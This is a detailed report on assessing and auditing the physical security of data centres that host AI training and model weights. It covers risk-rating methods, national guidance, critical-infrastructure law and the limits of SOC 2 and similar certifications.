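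A large tenant may need years to leave a data centre, even though shares in the company that owns it can change hands in a day. Australia's defence department kept sensitive files in a Sydney data centre owned by Global Switch, a British company. After Chinese investors bought nearly half of Global Switch's parent in 2016, the department decided to move the files by 2020, but it later extended its contract to 2025. A review before a sale is therefore much more useful than one afterwards, and a tenant can ask for a right to leave if the owner changes.

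Both the United States and China restrict the use of some foreign equipment. Since 2020 US law has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. In 2025 China reportedly told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and to remove them from projects less than 30 percent complete.

The country of manufacture is a crude measure of danger, because a Chinese-made cooling controller that accepts remote updates could shut down a data hall, while a Chinese-made steel rack could not. A blanket ban by country is easier to enforce because inspectors only have to read labels. But it reduces the choice of transformers and batteries, which may already be hard to get, and does nothing about flaws in equipment from friendly countries.

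### Promises in a crisis

An agreement is good evidence of what two governments wanted when they signed it, but much weaker evidence of what a later government would do in a war or after a coup, when the consequences of breaking the agreement may matter more than its wording. An agreement can also give inspectors a right of entry, so that refusing them entry serves as an early warning.

Seizing the campus could cost the UAE a lot. Its first phase costs about $30 billion, and the Commerce Department values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, so Washington could inflict an equal loss by freezing 3 percent of that investment. The threat is credible, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. But having those reserves within Western reach did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

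The UAE's conduct in the war with Iran is also better evidence than a signed agreement, but Emirati and American interests largely coincided in that crisis. A dispute over China would be a better test, for example if the US government told G42 to cut off a customer that the UAE wanted to keep.

The United States itself may change the terms. In just over two years, it created and abolished an approval programme for foreign data centres, and it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which was meant to expand that programme. In July 2026 it granted G42 licence-free access for a campus that will take years to build, but that access lasts just under nine months.

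## How assessors judge the risk of a site

A bank has to weigh flood maps, crime figures, engineering drawings and political forecasts before it rents space in a data centre. In Singapore the usual method is a threat and vulnerability risk assessment (TVRA), a structured study of what could harm a site, how exposed the site is and what risk remains after protection. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, asks for a TVRA of every data centre those firms use.

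### What MAS asks for

Under MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021), the assessment should identify a data centre's "potential vulnerabilities and weaknesses" and the protection it needs against "physical and environmental threats". The guidelines give flooding, fire, natural disasters, terrorism, power surges and electromagnetic interference as examples. The assessment should also consider "the political and economic climate of the country in which the DCs are located", but the guidelines give no further guidance on political risk, such as a list of events, a rating scale or a suggested source of data.

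The guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows their spirit when supervising it. Its binding rules are in separate notices, and in June 2026 it proposed changes to 11 of these, covering risk assessment among other subjects, according to WongPartnership's *MAS consultation on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026).

A TVRA has no pass mark, so the claim by many operators in Singapore that their buildings meet "TVRA requirements" means less than it seems to. Singtel's *Assessing the threat and vulnerability risk for data centres*, which quotes an earlier edition of the guidelines, points out that some older sites have weaknesses that are hard to remove. A building may have a car park inside it, where a vehicle bomb could go off, or stand in an industrial park whose landlord forbids high fences. Singtel was promoting its own newer data centres,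 but a tenant should still ask about both problems.

### Working through a fictional site

Suppose an AI company rents a 100-megawatt data centre on a river plain, in a country with a hostile neighbour. The company trains a model there and keeps the weights on site.

The assessor first defines what needs protecting. The *Risk Assessment Advisory for Critical Infrastructure*, from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), suggests deciding which service matters, then which sites provide it, then which components those sites cannot do without. Here the service is training, and the components include the accelerators, the weights, the substation and the cooling pumps. This sequence helps the assessor notice cheap but very important parts, such as the controller that restarts the pumps.

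Assessors next list the threats to the site. Microsoft's *Datacenter threat, vulnerability, and risk assessment*, which describes the method the company uses for its own sites, sorts threats into four groups. External threats include terrorism, armed attack, arson and plane crashes, while internal ones include theft and sabotage by people with access. The other two groups are natural hazards, such as floods and earthquakes, and environmental conditions, such as heat, water shortages and pandemics. Microsoft's examples leave out equipment failure, which causes many serious outages, and a state's legal powers, such as seizure or sanctions. Microsoft may deal with these elsewhere, but an assessor who copied the list would miss them.

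The assessor then gathers local evidence, such as hazard models, the utility's outage records and police figures. Microsoft uses independent assessments of the country, the city and the site, each of which can reveal risks the others miss. A country study covers the chance of war, but only a site study would show that there is a weapons supplier next door, as there is at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo.

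A site walk tests the paperwork. It should start outside the fence, because attackers usually study a target before they act, as NPSA warns. The assessor notes what a stranger could photograph from a public road, then checks the substation, the generator yard, the cooling equipment and the loading bay. The British guide to data centre security, written by NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, supplies useful questions for the rest of the visit:

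- Do the communications cables enter by physically separate routes?
- Could an intruder reach the battery and generator rooms?
- Does the operator have enough guards and engineers to respond for days rather than hours?

NPSA adds that staff should run the building management system from a secure area, not the reception desk, and asks whether the system connects to customers' networks. It is also worth comparing the racks with the drawings. In the Dutch failure of July 2026, a row of racks lost power, apparently because its equipment did not match the plan.

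### Rating the threats

The assessor then rates each threat for likelihood and impact, commonly from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. Microsoft starts with inherent risk, the risk a site would face without any protective measures. This is partly a guess, because every large data centre has some protection, such as a fence or a fire alarm.

The ratings mean little unless the assessor defines them. For the fictional site, each step up the scale represents a tenfold increase:

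| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | $100,000 |
| 2 | Once in 100 years | $1 million |
| 3 | Once in 10 years | $10 million |
| 4 | Once a year | $100 million |
| 5 | Ten times a year | $1 billion |

The assessor then accounts for existing controls. On this scale, a control that stops nine out of ten attacks lowers the likelihood by one step. A control can also reduce the impact, as when a fire wall confines a fire to one generator. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these reductions.

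| Threat | Inherent risk | Main controls | Residual risk | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider copies the weights | 3 × 5 = 15 | Two-person rule, limit on outbound data | 2 × 5 = 10 | $10 million |
| Cooling stops after a voltage dip | 4 × 3 = 12 | Backup power for controllers, automatic shutdown | 3 × 2 = 6 | $100,000 |
| Arson in the generator yard | 2 × 4 = 8 | Fire walls between generators | 2 × 3 = 6 | $100,000 |
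| Missile or drone strike | 1 × 5 = 5 | None that changes the rating | 1 × 5 = 5 | $1 million |
| River floods the substation | 2 × 4 = 8 | Flood wall | 1 × 4 = 4 | $100,000 |

Credit for controls is the easiest part of the calculation to inflate. Microsoft relies on its own specialists to judge how well its controls work, and they may be rating measures that they or their colleagues designed. Assessors get much better evidence from a trial break-in, or from having engineers cut the power to see whether the pumps restart. They should also check whether two controls depend on the same part, such as an electrical panel that supplies both the flood wall's pumps and the cooling pumps, because one fault could disable both.

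Real ratings look much like these. The American Security Project cites a January 2026 document in which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, rated the insider threat to the grid at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact. If the scale runs to five, multiplying the two gives a score of about 17.5 out of 25, close to the fictional site's 15 before controls. The decimals probably come from averaging several people's opinions, so the extra precision doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

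Someone then has to act on the results. MAS asks firms to name an owner for each risk, keep a register and define who may accept any remaining risk. The last rule matters because a site manager whose bonus depends on opening the hall should not be the one to accept the risk of an insider stealing the weights. In the fictional site's register, the security chief might be responsible for tightening escort rules by June and the engineering chief for testing the pump controllers by March. MAS also wants firms to insure against technology risks where they can.

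The last entry is a review date. CISC recommends a review at least once a year, while MAS asks for one whenever the threats change significantly or the site's surroundings change materially. The fictional site needs both rules. An assessment signed in January could be badly out of date by March if the hostile neighbour started firing at data centres, while a slower change might go unnoticed until the yearly review.

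### Why a catastrophe can rank below a nuisance

The missile strike has a lower residual score (1 × 5 = 5) than the cooling fault (3 × 2 = 6), so a manager who followed the ranking would deal with the cooling first. But the strike has an expected loss of $1 million a year (0.001 × $1 billion), ten times the cooling fault's $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million).

The ranking is wrong because the ratings count steps, and each step is a factor of ten. When quantities grow by factors of ten, multiplying them means adding their steps. On this particular scale, the expected loss works out as

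expected yearly loss in dollars = 10^(likelihood rating + impact rating).

Adding the ratings gives the strike 6 and the cooling fault 5, which correctly ranks the strike higher. Most catastrophes have one very high and one very low rating, and multiplying the ratings favours threats with two middling ones instead.

Adding the ratings puts the risks in the right order, but the scale is still coarse. Suppose that new escort rules cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of an insider theft, from one in 100 to one in 200. The likelihood rating stays at 2, so the score shows no benefit, even though the loss estimate falls from $10 million to $5 million a year, which easily justifies the cost. The scale also doesn't distinguish between very large losses. If the building and its chips are worth $4 billion, the strike's expected loss is $4 million a year, but its impact rating is still 5.

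Loss estimates are imprecise because nobody knows the yearly chance of a missile strike to within a factor of ten. If the chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected loss on $4 billion of assets is between $400,000 and $40 million a year. An assessor should report this range, because a single figure of $4 million would look more precise than it is.

Scenarios avoid the problem by ignoring likelihood at first. The assessor assumes that the strike has happened and asks what the company would lose, how long it would take to recover and what it would wish it had done. At the fictional site, the assessor quickly finds that the only copy of the weights was in the building. An encrypted copy abroad costs very little compared with training the model again. MAS takes the same approach to disaster recovery, asking firms to test their plans against the complete loss of their main site,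 whatever the probability. A simple rule for the register is to send every threat with an impact of 5 to the company's directors, even if its score is low.

Scenarios can also combine threats that the table treats separately. CISC calls this "convergence risk" and gives the example of a natural disaster, a compromised supplier and a tampering subcontractor affecting the same asset. At the fictional site, a flood could force an evacuation, leaving fewer guards to protect the weights just as outside repair crews arrive. Neither the flood row nor the insider row includes that possibility.

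Where a cloud region has several data centres, Microsoft aggregates their ratings to assess the whole region, but it does not publish the formula. A combined rating can hide a serious risk at one site. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 16 average 8, which looks tolerable even though the third site needs urgent work. Customers should therefore ask for the worst score as well as the combined one.

### Rating political risk

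Political risk is the hardest to rate, because wars and seizures are rare and depend on decisions that governments may not have made yet. Assessors usually start with an index, as Microsoft does for threats in general. Most indices are designed for investors and lenders. Brattle's *Country Risk* (2024), a guide to valuing investments, defines country risk as the extra political and economic risk of holding an asset in a particular country instead of a safer one. This includes inflation, tax changes and corruption as well as war.

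Military threats can count for little in a country risk index. The widely used International Country Risk Guide scores each country's political stability out of 100, with external conflict accounting for 12 of those points. If a country with 84 points lost all 10 of its points for external conflict and nothing else changed, it would fall to 74, which would move it only from "very low risk" to "low risk". In practice a war would also lower other scores, such as those for government stability and investment conditions, but an index like this is still a poor guide to whether a neighbour will fire missiles at a data centre.

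Valuation experts have similar doubts about their own numbers. FTI Consulting's *The Three C's of Country Risk in Valuation* calls the usual adjustments for country risk "inherently heuristic" and warns that popular reference points may be only partly related to the risks valuers have in mind. A data centre assessor who converts such an adjustment to a rating from 1 to 5 makes a further judgement.

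Small disagreements then have large effects. If one assessor rates the likelihood of a strike on the fictional site at 1, the residual score is 5 and the strike comes fourth on the list. If another rates it at 2, the score is 10 and the strike ties for first with the insider. Both ratings could be defended, since one assessor might rely on decades without an attack and the other on the neighbour's recent threats. Commercial interests can also influence the rating. An operator that needs permits from the host government has little incentive to report that the same government might seize the building.

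Splitting "political risk" into separate events makes the judgement easier to check. A missile strike, a seizure, a secret demand for data, a sanctions order and a refusal of visas for repair engineers have different causes and need different defences. For each event, the assessor can ask who might cause it, whether they have the means and whether they have shown any intention. CISC recommends these questions for all deliberate threats, and uses likelihood and consequence for natural hazards. Several assessors can then rate each event independently, compare their reasons and agree on warning signs that would change the rating. For a site in the Gulf, those signs might include a public list of target companies, insurers withdrawing cover or an embassy sending staff home.

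Rating capability and intent separately would have worked better in the Gulf than using a national average. Before March 2026, an assessor could have rated Iran's capability as high, because it had many drones and missiles and the UAE was within range. Intent would have been much harder to rate, since nobody had yet attacked a large cloud company's data centre in a war. By the end of that month, Iran had hit data centres and published a list of companies it might attack, so both ratings should have been high.

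### Did published assessments change after March 2026?

Published guidance shows little sign of change. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the first strikes on Amazon's sites, the British guide still carried its February 2023 date and ranked disruptive attacks below attacks on data. Five weeks is a short time for two government agencies to revise a document, so this is only weak evidence of neglect. MAS's 2021 sentence on the political climate was already broad enough to cover the strikes.

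Even a law that Singapore drafted after the strikes focuses on accidents. The government's announcement, MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), lists technical failures, power and cooling problems, fires and "other physical or operational incidents" as examples of the risks. The last phrase could include an attack, but the three incidents the ministry cites as background are two cooling failures and a fire. The focus on accidents is reasonable because Singapore has had outages but no air raids.

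Outsiders have almost no way to see whether an individual site's rating has changed. Microsoft's public description of its method contains no scores, and no major operator appears to have published ratings for the same site from before and after March. The steep rise in the price of war insurance in the Gulf is better public evidence that professionals changed their minds, but it reflects a whole market and does not directly show the risk to one building.

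### Guidance from Singapore, Britain and Australia

All three countries recommend the same basic sequence: identifying assets, identifying threats, rating the risks, making fixes and reviewing. They differ more in whom they address and what they count as harm.

Singapore has separate guidance for tenants and operators. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) addresses financial firms, which may use data centres in many countries, so it makes sense that it asks about the host country's politics. The *Advisory Guidelines for Resilience and Security of Data Centres* (2025), from the telecoms and media regulator IMDA, are for operators in Singapore and do not mention political risk. They advise operators to work out how long customers can tolerate the loss of a service, then assess the likelihood and consequences of each threat, and correct their plans after regular tests. They also cover practical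 hazards that a security specialist might overlook, such as damage to cables that are bent too tightly.

The British guide addresses both operators and customers, and calls for each to keep a separate risk strategy. One of its seven risk areas is geography and ownership, but the guide focuses mainly on which governments can demand data, and names China and Russia as examples. A reader who followed it closely would examine a site's legal position carefully but might not check whether the site was within missile range.

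CISC has the broadest view of geopolitics. It lists regional conflict, sanctions and the use of trade agreements as leverage, mostly because they can interrupt supplies or change what foreign spies want. It also asks operators to count harm to both their own business and the country, which can change a rating considerably. An hour's outage that costs the operator $1 million in refunds rates only 2 on the fictional site's impact scale, but it might rate 4 if the hall also handled ambulance dispatch.

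For an AI site abroad, the best approach is to combine CISC's steps for finding critical components, the British questions for the site walk, and MAS's rule for when to repeat the assessment. None of the three includes a method for rating the chance of war.

### When a data centre counts as critical infrastructure

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. The label can bring legal duties, government help or both, depending on the country.

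In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 treats data storage and processing as a separate sector. The company responsible for a critical site must do what is "reasonably practicable" to reduce the risks to it. That wording leaves room for judgement, though it clearly covers a $2 million flood wall that prevents a likely $100 million loss and clearly excludes missile defence for a commercial data hall.

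Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators closer contact with the security agencies and more government support in an emergency, but no new legal duties. The government proposed those separately in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, which covers most data centres of 1 megawatt or more. The EU already regulates data centre providers under its main cybersecurity law.

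Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The largest cloud companies will need a licence, as will colocation and cloud data centres with at least 10 megawatts of IT capacity. About two thirds of the country's 70 data centres are large enough to need one. Licence holders must manage physical and cyber risks, prepare recovery plans and report serious disruptions. *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, The Straits Times, 2026) puts the maximum fine at S$1 million or 10 percent of a company's yearly turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The detailed rules are still to come, so operators don't yet know what physical protection the regulator will expect.

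The security licence does not cover data centres that a company uses only for its own purposes. A developer that trained a model in its own 50-megawatt building and sold no computing would apparently not need the licence, but a colocation company that rented the same building to the developer would need one. The exemption makes sense for a law meant to protect shared services, but it means that the licence requirements do not protect valuable model weights in a private building.

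### The American debate

A presidential memorandum of April 2024 assigns a lead agency to each of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors. Data centres fall under several sectors, depending on what they do. The American Security Project wants the president to make AI data centres the seventeenth sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

Its main argument is that no single agency is responsible when somebody attacks a data centre. A lead agency could coordinate the response, set minimum standards and study how a failure would spread to water, power and communications. Designation would also make it easier to write incident-reporting rules for data centres, which would help fill the gaps in the public record of break-ins. Federal cloud systems already have physical security rules, but most privately owned infrastructure does not have to follow them. No federal law requires background checks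 for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

Opponents can reply that data centres already belong to existing sectors, chiefly information technology and communications, and that another sector would add meetings and paperwork. Sector status alone also creates few duties, because most American sectors rely heavily on voluntary cooperation and binding rules usually need a separate law, as they did in Britain. The American Security Project itself asks for more money and staff for CISA, which suggests that the agency would struggle to take on a new sector with its current resources. A leaked government list of critical sites could also help an attacker choose a target.

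The strongest objection is that the government should choose which sites to protect by the services they support. A hospital needs its records whether they come from an AI campus or an old server room. Since 2019 CISA has kept a list of national critical functions, such as providing medical care and operating payment systems, which regulators could use to find the buildings that support them. The American Security Project proposes instead to limit the new sector to the largest AI sites, using a threshold from a 2025 executive order on projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. That threshold would include a 300-megawatt campus that only trains models and can pause for a week without harming the public, but exclude a 20-megawatt hall that runs a region's emergency calls. A size threshold is easier to apply and would capture many of the sites worth spying on, but a regulator worried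 about outages should first identify the services an outage would interrupt.

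## What security audits and certificates check

An assessor decides what protection a data centre needs, and an auditor checks whether the operator has the protection it says it has. Tenants can rarely test an operator's doors and generators themselves, so they usually rely on auditors' reports and certificates.

The SOC 2 report is one of the most common security audit reports. It follows a standard set by the American accounting profession for service providers. Operators normally show these reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, but copies of two are on public websites. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* covers 16 data centres in Frankfurt and two in Düsseldorf for 2023. Equinix's *SOC 2 Report for Global Data Center Housing Services* covers sites around the world for the year to October 2022. Both companies rent out colocation space and hired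 the same audit firm.

### How an audit works

The company under audit chooses the scope, meaning the buildings, services and period that the auditors examine. A SOC 2 audit always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as availability or confidentiality. Digital Realty added availability and included five services: space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It left out cross-connects, the cables that join customers' racks to each other and to telecoms companies. A tenant worried about tapped cables would learn from the report who can enter the building, but little about how staff install and protect the cables.

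The company also writes down its controls, which are measures such as a camera, a locked door or a rule that visitors show identification. In a Type 1 audit, the auditors judge whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 audit, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, which makes the result much more useful. Both public reports are Type 2.

Auditors gather evidence by interviewing staff, watching procedures and inspecting records. Interviews alone are weak evidence, so auditors usually combine them with another method. For example, auditors tested whether Equinix had engineers on site or on call day and night by questioning staff, reading the rotas for a sample of sites and months, and looking at alarm messages from the building management system. At Digital Realty, auditors walked through the data centres to look for two-factor locks,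 badges, visitor logs and cameras. They also read the door system's logs to see whether guards had dealt with alerts.

Auditors seldom check every badge request or repair in a year. They get a complete list, preferably straight from the computer system, and examine a sample from it. An incomplete list makes the test unreliable, because auditors cannot select items missing from it.

When a control fails a test, the auditors record an exception. They then decide whether the exceptions are serious enough to change their overall opinion. A clean opinion means the controls worked "in all material respects", which leaves room for some failures. At seven of the 94 Equinix sites sampled, nobody had carried out the yearly "pull-the-plug" test of disaster recovery during the audit period. Equinix responded that it had tested two of the seven in November 2022, just after the period ended, and would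 test the other five in 2023. The auditors did not check this response and gave Equinix a clean opinion. That may be reasonable for a company with so many sites, but the exception matters more than the overall opinion to a tenant at one of the seven.

### One leaver's door pass

Under control CC6.4.4 in Digital Realty's report, when an employee or contractor leaves, the personnel department opens a ticket and the security team must cancel the person's physical access within one business day of being notified.

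Suppose a technician leaves their job on a Thursday, and the personnel department opens a ticket that afternoon. The security team cancels the technician's badge on Friday morning and records the change in a second ticket. Months later, the auditors happen to pick this technician from a list of the year's leavers. They compare the times on the two tickets, check that the technician is no longer on the list of people with access to the data centre, and conclude that the control worked.

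If the second ticket were dated Tuesday 6 June, the auditors would record an exception. They would probably also ask whether anyone had used the badge after the technician left, and whether another control, such as the yearly review of access rights, would have caught the mistake. In the real audit, they found no exceptions among the leavers they sampled.

The report does not give the size of that sample. Auditors often choose about 25 items for a control that operates frequently. If 2 percent of badge cancellations were late, a random sample of 25 would include no late ones about 60 percent of the time (0.98^25). If 11 percent were late, it would still include none about 5 percent of the time. A result of "no exceptions" is therefore good evidence that the process usually works, but weak evidence that no former employee still has a working badge.

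As worded, the control's deadline for cancelling a badge runs from the notification that someone has left. If a contractor's employer takes two weeks to report a departure and the security team cancels the badge the next day, the control passes, even though the badge worked for two weeks after it should have stopped.

### What the main schemes require

A company chooses its own controls to meet SOC 2's broad criteria, and auditors test those controls. Other schemes set more specific requirements, especially for buildings and equipment.

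| Scheme | Location | Access | Power, cooling and fire | Foreign jurisdiction and armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No fixed rule | Entry for authorised people only, by controls the company chooses | Controls the company chooses, if it includes availability | No specific requirement for either |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Depends on the company's risk assessment | Perimeters, entry controls, monitoring | Utilities, fire, flood and other physical threats | The company must identify relevant laws; attack falls under general physical threats |
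| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Study of natural hazards and dangerous neighbours | Four protection classes for areas of the site | Four availability classes, plus fire and environmental protection | No test of foreign jurisdiction; attack only if the risk study includes it |
| TIA-942 | Distance from flood zones, airports and major roads | Detailed measures that rise over four ratings | Four ratings for power, cooling and other systems | No test of foreign jurisdiction; some bullet-resistant features, nothing against missiles |
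| Uptime tiers | Only in a separate award for operations | Not covered | Four tiers of spare capacity and fault tolerance | Neither |
| C5 (2020 edition) | Disclosure of where the provider processes data; redundant sites far enough apart | Perimeters, entry controls, logs | Fire, water, power and cooling | Disclosure of jurisdiction and rules for handling government requests; no specific test for attack |
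| NIST SP 800-53 in FedRAMP | At the High level, placing equipment to limit damage from hazards | Access lists, guards, visitor records, monitoring | Emergency power, fire, temperature, water | The High level keeps data under US jurisdiction; terrorism is one example of a hazard |

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, but a company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A certificate lasts three years, and auditors make shorter visits during that time. The certificate alone shows very little about the building, so buyers should ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has included.

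EN 50600 is a European standard for data centre buildings, and ISO/IEC 22237 is its international counterpart. Both apply protection classes for access to areas rather than to a whole site, so a site might have a Class 2 office and a Class 4 data hall. Class 1 areas are open to the public or nearly so, while Class 4 areas admit only named staff who need to be there and visitors they accompany. An operator that advertises "Class 4" should say which rooms it means and whether the class refers to protection or availability.

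TIA-942, an American standard, and Uptime Institute's tiers are mainly about keeping computers running. At Tier III, staff can maintain any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting the computers down. A Tier IV site should also survive a single equipment failure, but even this tier does not require a locked front door. Uptime's certificate for design documents covers only the drawings and expires after two years, because Uptime wants to test the finished building.

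C5, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, is the most informative of these schemes about foreign jurisdiction. It requires providers to disclose which laws apply to them and where they process data, and to have lawyers examine government requests. But unlike France's SecNumCloud, C5 does not exclude providers because of who owns them, so an American provider can pass a C5 audit and still have to obey a warrant under the CLOUD Act.

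FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use. It takes its controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures. The catalogue includes controls that cover signal leakage, electromagnetic pulses and the choice of site, but none of NIST's three standard baselines requires them, so FedRAMP approval is not evidence of TEMPEST protection. The SL5 draft also builds on this catalogue, but takes its construction rules from those for SCIFs because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the catalogue has no direct equivalent.

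A company can also match its controls to a scheme's requirements without passing that scheme's audit. Digital Realty's report ends with a table that matches the company's controls to NIST's physical controls at the moderate level. The auditors state that they did not test this part of the report.

None of the seven schemes sets a standard for surviving a drone or missile strike. Microsoft includes armed attack among the threats in its site assessments, so a customer may learn more about that danger from a risk assessment than from a certificate. Digital Realty's examples of external risks include natural catastrophes, new laws and competition, but not war.

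### Who checks the fence, the rack and the weights?

Companies under audit often depend on suppliers. Under the inclusive method, the auditors also test the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report identifies the supplier's role but leaves out its controls. Schellman, the firm that audited both Digital Realty and Equinix, links the choice to whether the supplier will cooperate fully with the audit.

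Equinix used carve-outs for one site in Chicago and one in Seoul, where Digital Realty and Samsung SDS were responsible for environmental protection, such as power and fire equipment. The auditors did not examine those controls, and the report does not describe them. The auditors' opinion on Equinix holds only if the suppliers' controls worked. A customer in the Chicago building would also need a report from Digital Realty that covers Chicago, because the one on its German sites does not.

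Data centre and cloud companies commonly depend on other companies for physical security. Flexential, an American data centre and cloud company, names Equinix as the supplier that houses its cloud hardware in Europe. ColoHouse, a colocation company, relied on Digital Realty for physical security in 2018. The guards may therefore work for a company that the customer has no contract with.

Suppose an AI developer rents servers from a cloud firm, which leases a data hall from a colocation operator. Each company has a SOC 2 report that covers its own work and excludes its suppliers' work.

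| Part of the site | Operator's report | Cloud firm's report | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, guards, generators | Tested | Carved out | Carved out |
| Racks, servers, repairs | Tested only up to the door of the hall | Tested | Carved out |
| Weights, keys, logins | Outside the service | Tested for the cloud firm's own administrators | Tested for the developer's staff |

Even with all three reports, the developer can miss a gap between the companies. Suppose one of the cloud firm's engineers resigns, and the cloud firm cancels the engineer's login that day but forgets to tell the operator. The engineer can still walk into the hall, yet all three companies could get clean opinions, because the cloud firm's auditors see that the login is gone and the operator's auditors find no request that the operator ignored.

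This could happen at a site with Digital Realty's controls. The company cancels the badge of a customer's employee when the customer asks, and its yearly review of access to customers' suites covers only its own employees and contractors. It advises customers to review their access lists, but a reader could easily overlook this advice because the company's SOC 2 report also states that customers need no controls of their own for Digital Realty to meet its commitments.

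A memory tap might also escape all three audits, because none of them requires anyone to open a server and look for an extra circuit board. The operator's auditors test the doors, the cloud firm's auditors read repair tickets, and the developer's auditors check who can log in. The operator's auditors might not check whether people carry drives out of the building, either. Digital Realty treated the SOC 2 criterion on moving and removing information as not applicable, saying that the audited systems do not send data outside their own boundaries and that it does not manage customers' logins.

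Audits also leave gaps beyond the site. The American Security Project points out that inspections concentrate on the data centre itself, while other regulators are responsible for the control systems of the utilities that supply it. All three companies could pass their audits while depending on a poorly guarded substation.

The reports may also cover different periods. If the operator's report ends in October and the developer's in December, no auditor has tested the fence for the last two months of the developer's year. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but auditors do not normally check that statement.

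A joint test would close several of these gaps. The three companies could pool their lists of recent leavers and try to open the hall door with 20 of the old badges. They could also hire a tester to start outside the fence and try to reach a marked server that holds dummy weights. The developer would need the right to run such tests in its contract with the cloud firm, and the cloud firm would need the same right from the operator. A small tenant may lack the bargaining power to get that right.

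### Failures at audited sites

Sites often fail after passing audits or inspections. AWS's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits covered both of its Gulf regions before the strikes of March 2026. OVHcloud held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for several services when its Strasbourg data centre burned down in 2021. The battery that started the 2025 fire in Daejeon belonged to a set that had passed inspection three months earlier.

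In November 2025 a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for about ten hours. CyrusOne advertised SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 for its data centres. Workers had reportedly not followed the normal procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Auditors who sample maintenance records could easily miss such a mistake, because the procedure existed and staff may have followed it on every day sampled.

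These cases are weaker evidence against certificates than they seem, because nearly all large commercial data centres have at least one. If 950 of 1,000 sites were certified, and 1 percent of certified sites and 3 percent of the others had a major failure each year, an average of 9.5 certified and 1.5 uncertified sites would fail. About 86 percent of the failures would be at certified sites, even though these were only a third as likely to fail. No public study appears to have measured the real rates, so it is unclear how much certificates reduce the risk, if at all.

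Auditors say that they test a company's stated controls over a past period and do not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Digital Realty's auditors promise "reasonable assurance" and warn that people make mistakes, get around controls and stop following procedures. They add that controls can become inadequate when conditions change.

This is a good answer for the Gulf, since no scheme required AWS's auditors to check whether a building could withstand a drone. It is less convincing for fires and cooling failures, because customers reasonably expect an audit of "availability" to cover common causes of outages. At Digital Realty, the auditors confirmed that each site had fire suppression equipment and read the maintenance reports. Those checks would reveal a missing or neglected system, but not whether the system could put out a lithium battery fire, which the one in Daejeon failed to do.

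Some records also expire before anyone needs them. Digital Realty keeps camera recordings for at least 90 days, or for as long as local law allows. The auditors found that this control worked. But a company that discovers a theft of model weights seven months after it happened would probably find no footage of the people who entered the hall.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient because the company under audit chooses and pays them, and can hire a different auditor the next year. American accounting firms review each other's work every three years, but customers seldom see how thoroughly an auditor tested a particular site. A buyer can judge a report partly by its detail, since exceptions reported with numbers, such as seven sites out of 94, suggest that the auditor checked the sites.

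Certificates can also be fraudulent. In 2024 US prosecutors alleged that the head of a Maryland technology company had invented an auditor called "Uptime Council" to certify a data centre and win a contract with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Customers can easily check a claimed tier against Uptime Institute's published list of the sites it has certified.

### Do the new AI audits reach the building?

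On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, under the accord each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

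On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published commitments cover what models can do and whether they break into other systems, but do not mention people breaking into the data centres that house the models.

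The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify what the auditors must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. A company could therefore include its data centres in the audit, and it would have good reason to, because someone who can tamper with a server may also be able to disable the software that monitors the model. But an auditor who never visits a data centre would not obviously breach the accord.

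Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. These two duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

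The framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices" for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. A technician who copies weights from a rack is an insider, so a developer could sensibly include guards and locks in this description. But the audit provisions never mention data centres or physical security, and a developer might argue that "cybersecurity" covers only software and networks.

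What the auditor has to check depends heavily on what the developer writes in its framework. If the developer promises that two people will be present whenever someone opens a rack, the auditor has to consider whether it keeps that promise. The auditor could reasonably skip the racks if the developer promises only encryption and strong passwords.

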